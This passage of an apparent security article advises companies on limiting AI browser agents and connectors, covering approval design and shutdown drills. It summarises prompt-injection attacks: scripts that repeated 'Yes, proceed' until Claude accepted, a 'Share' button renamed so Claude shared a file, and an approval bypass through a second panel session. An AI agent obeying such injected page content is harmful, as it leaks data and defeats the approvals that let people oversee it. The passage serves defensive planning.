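Employees will still want extensions in their everyday profiles, and browser makers have added some controls over which ones can run. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a setting that disables extensions whose risk score from the security firm LayerX or Spin.AI exceeds a threshold. Another setting blocks whole store categories, such as games. Chrome 148 was due to begin a gradual rollout of both. Edge 145 can detect and revoke malicious extensions installed from outside approved channels, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Edge 145 lands with major enterprise security upgrades* (2026).

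These filters help remove obviously bad extensions, but they are weaker than an allowlist because a score based mainly on permissions could still let the layout tool through.

If an employee needs Claude and other extensions in the same profile, the company can protect particular pages. Google lets administrators list up to 100 addresses where extensions cannot insert scripts, read cookies or alter traffic. Protecting claude.ai would block the route that LayerX used. The administrator would have to exempt Claude's own extension if it needed access there, and check that it still worked.

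All of this assumes the policies stay in place on the laptop. Google plans to add protection against local policy tampering, which suggests that someone with enough control of the machine can currently interfere with the policies. A limit on the portal account would still apply after such tampering, because the portal enforces it on its own servers.

### Choosing between the browser and a connector

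Where a connector exists, it is usually a better choice for the agent than a browser, even a browser that can reach only the portal.

| | Browser agent | Connector |
|---|---|---|
| What limits it | The account's rights on each permitted site | The operations its developer wrote, and the token's scope |
| What its log shows | Pages, clicks and typed text, perhaps without screenshots | A named operation with its values |
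| What makes it fail | A redesigned page, a small control or a pop-up | A changed interface or an expired credential |
| When the employee is away | Usually stops when the browser closes | Can keep working for as long as it can renew its token |
| No programming interface | Works | Impossible |

A connector can limit an agent's actions more tightly than a web page can, because a developer can leave operations out. On the supplier portal's web page, the agent can click "Change bank details" if the account it uses has that permission. A connector to the same portal could offer only "look up order", even if the supplier refused to create a read-only account.

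Reliability also favours connectors, although the evidence is indirect. Vardanyan reports that a production browser agent completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tests, compared with 95.7% for people. In October 2025, Atlas often chose the wrong day on calendar controls with cells 24 pixels wide, and sometimes spent several minutes trying. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably out of date. WebGames also compares agents with people, not connectors.

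Some of the causes are in the web pages rather than in the model. Vardanyan notes that Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their interface as a picture, so the browser has no list of buttons to give the agent. A ledger connector avoids this because it receives the due date as a labelled value, and the ledger can reject a date in the wrong format. The ledger would still accept a well-formed date that the model had misread from the invoice.

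A browser agent is most useful where no API exists. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Shifts to Agent Governance* (2026), Microsoft made agents that click and type in websites and desktop programs generally available in Copilot Studio on 13 May, and presented them as a way to automate software that has no API. The supplier portal is a typical case, since the supplier has little reason to build an API for one customer's invoice assistant.

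A mixed design therefore suits the invoice job, with the agent using the browser for the portal and connectors for mail and the ledger. This arrangement also produces four pairs. If the supplier later offers an API, the company can replace the browser with a portal connector. Adding the connector without removing the browser would leave the old route open.

### What an approval has to show

One of the four remaining pairs, creating a ledger entry, can cost money. The company can require the clerk to approve entries that look unusual, but this only works if the approval covers what the agent will actually do.

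LayerX found two ways around approvals in Claude's extension. At confirmation requests, the attacking script repeatedly sent "Yes, proceed", and Claude eventually accepted this even when the request called for a specific reply. The script also renamed a "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it. Claude treated this as a request for feedback, but the click shared a file with an outsider.

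The renamed button would also have misled a person who looked at the page. An approval message should therefore take its description from the request that the software is about to send, not from the page or the model that has just read it. LayerX recommends tying each approval to a specific action and making it valid only once.

For the ledger, a connector could do this as follows:

1. The agent asks the connector to create a draft. The connector stores the exact request without running it.
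2. The connector writes the approval message from the stored request and the ledger's own records: "Create draft: paper supplier, €480, account ending 7731. Account on file ends 2204."
3. The clerk approves or refuses in the ledger's phone app, which neither a web page nor a browser extension can change.
4. The connector runs the stored request once and deletes the approval. If the agent changes the amount or repeats the request, the clerk has to approve again.

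In this design the connector enforces the approval, which is safer than relying on the agent's own panel. After Anthropic moved approvals into Claude's side panel, LayerX opened another session of the panel that behaved as if the user had turned approvals off.

Actions on web pages are harder to describe this way, because the same click can do different things on different pages. The browser can at least show the page's real origin. In Edge's preview, Copilot also asked for the user's input for sign-in and for final saving and submitting. Mynavi News describes the version released in November as handing sign-ins and payments over to the user and asking for confirmation before other sensitive actions. Still and Berschadski explain that Google's agent similarly pauses for purchases and for sending email.

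### How many approvals people will read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that requests for confirmation often stopped their own simple injections. But they argue against relying on users' attention, because people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. They cite three studies from 2007 to 2010, including one on browser phishing warnings and one on the prompts Windows displays before a program makes system changes.

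Those studies are good reason to expect fatigue, but they predate AI agents, so they don't measure how often an employee would approve a bad request from one. Recent tests of agent defences don't measure this either. The 2026 *SPIDES* experiments counted approvals but assumed the user always answered correctly. Zenity's attack on Google Drive through Claude needed the victim to approve a plausible plan, but the demonstration didn't measure how many employees would refuse.

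At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, a clerk who processed 50 invoices a day would face 92 approval requests, nearly all for legitimate actions. If the connector required approval only when the account number differed from the one on file or the amount differed from the order, the clerk might see two or three requests a day, and each would involve a discrepancy worth checking.

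Narrowing the agent's authority also reduces the number of questions it has to ask. For example, an agent that can't open payroll doesn't need to ask for permission to do so. It is probably better for a clerk to review an unfamiliar bank account than a list of sites that an administrator could have restricted beforehand.

### Reviewing changes

The four-pair result applies to one configuration at one point in time. If someone signs the agent's profile in to another application with four operations, the total rises to eight, unless the site list blocks that application. With both a restricted account and a site list, one mistake doesn't immediately widen the agent's access.

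A reviewer should redo the count when an extension requests new permissions, a connector adds an operation, a token's scope grows or the agent's account gets a new role. Comparing an extension's new manifest with the approved one will reveal a request for access to more sites but not a change in which messages the extension trusts, so the reviewer also has to read the vendor's release notes and any security reports.

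Microsoft has begun to automate part of this work. @IT describes a preview feature in Microsoft Defender that shows which computer an agent runs on, which MCP servers it connects to, which identities are involved and which cloud resources those identities can reach. This view is similar to the graph of influence, although it seems to leave out the supplier whose email the agent reads. Support for agents on employees' machines began with OpenClaw.

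### Switching the agent off

An administrator who suspects that an attacker is controlling the assistant has to close each route separately.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the extension remotely | The agent's clicks in that browser | Connectors, and any copied cookies |
| Change the browser's site policy | New visits to the blocked sites | Access on laptops that have not received the change |
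| End the agent's sessions at the portal | Requests with existing cookies, including copies | Connectors, and new sign-ins if the account is still active |
| Disable the agent's account at the identity provider | New sign-ins and new managed connections | Existing sessions and tokens, for up to eight hours at Notion |
| Revoke the OAuth grant at the mail provider | Renewal of the token | An access token already issued, often for up to an hour |

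The administrator should first disable the account, end its sessions at the portal, and revoke the grants for mail and the ledger, because these steps don't depend on the laptop receiving anything. Browser policies are too slow to be the first step. Microsoft says a change to Copilot's sites may take up to 90 minutes to reach devices. Google says most changes to its settings arrive within minutes, but some users may not get them for a full day.

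Clearing a browser's cookies doesn't disable copies that someone has already made. Chrome now supports Device Bound Session Credentials, which let a website tie a session to one computer so that a copied cookie is much harder to use elsewhere. The feature works only on websites that adopt it, and it doesn't stop an agent in the original browser from using the session. For the second half of 2026, Google also planned a preview of a feature that lets the identity provider Okta clear a managed profile's cookies remotely.

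The only way to know how long all this takes is to practise. In a drill, the administrator could:

1. Have the agent do one harmless thing through each route, such as viewing an order, listing a message and reading a ledger entry.
2. Carry out the shutdown and note the time of each step.
3. Repeat the same three requests every few minutes, using the existing session and tokens, until all of them fail.
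4. Search the applications' logs for requests that succeeded after the shutdown began.

The test has to use the old session and tokens, because a failed attempt to sign in again shows only that the company has blocked new access. If the old access lasts another hour, an agent that makes a request every ten seconds could make 360 more requests. If the ledger token takes that long to expire, the company might ask the ledger's provider to issue shorter-lived tokens or to check each token's status on every call.

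A drill should also include restoring access, because administrators who don't know how to bring the assistant back may hesitate to switch it off when evidence of a problem is weak.

### Avoiding browser agents, or managing them

Some experts doubt that companies should use browser agents at all. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid them until researchers and vendors design a better security architecture, because no model reliably resists every injection.

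Gartner, a research and advisory firm, gave companies similar advice in January. According to Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Gartner recommended blocking AI browsers for now and running pilots once the technology is more secure. It said the pilots should involve employees who understand AI well, and only low-risk tasks without sensitive data or critical applications. Gartner also suggested trying tools from vendors a company already trusts, with Edge as a possible example for companies that keep their data in Microsoft 365.

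Microsoft and Google argue that managing the agent's browsing makes the risk acceptable. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) emphasises that administrators choose the sites, that the organisation's data-protection rules still apply while Copilot browses, and that users can pause or stop it. Microsoft also presents Copilot's browsing as a way for employees to save time without turning to unapproved AI tools. Both companies sell the products they recommend, and Microsoft's managed browsing for other vendors' agents requires a Microsoft 365 E5 licence.

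Unapproved tools are still a serious concern, because a company that blocks every agent may find employees using personal accounts on other machines, where it has no site list, no transcripts and no way to revoke access. A site list limits what a successful injection can reach, from 48 pairs to four in the invoice example. It can't make a model resist injection, so it doesn't answer the Washington researchers' objection.

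The advice to avoid these agents applies to an employee's everyday browser, which is signed in to mail, payroll and customer records while the agent reads pages that anyone may have written. It also applies to tasks where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as changing a supplier's bank details, approving payments or managing live servers. A person should keep doing those tasks, or the company should use a connector with the checks written in code.

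The case for managed use is strongest when the job is repetitive, it involves a few known sites without APIs, the agent has its own restricted account, and someone can correct its errors. Looking up an order in the supplier portal with a read-only account meets all these conditions, but reading the clerk's whole mailbox in the same browser would not.
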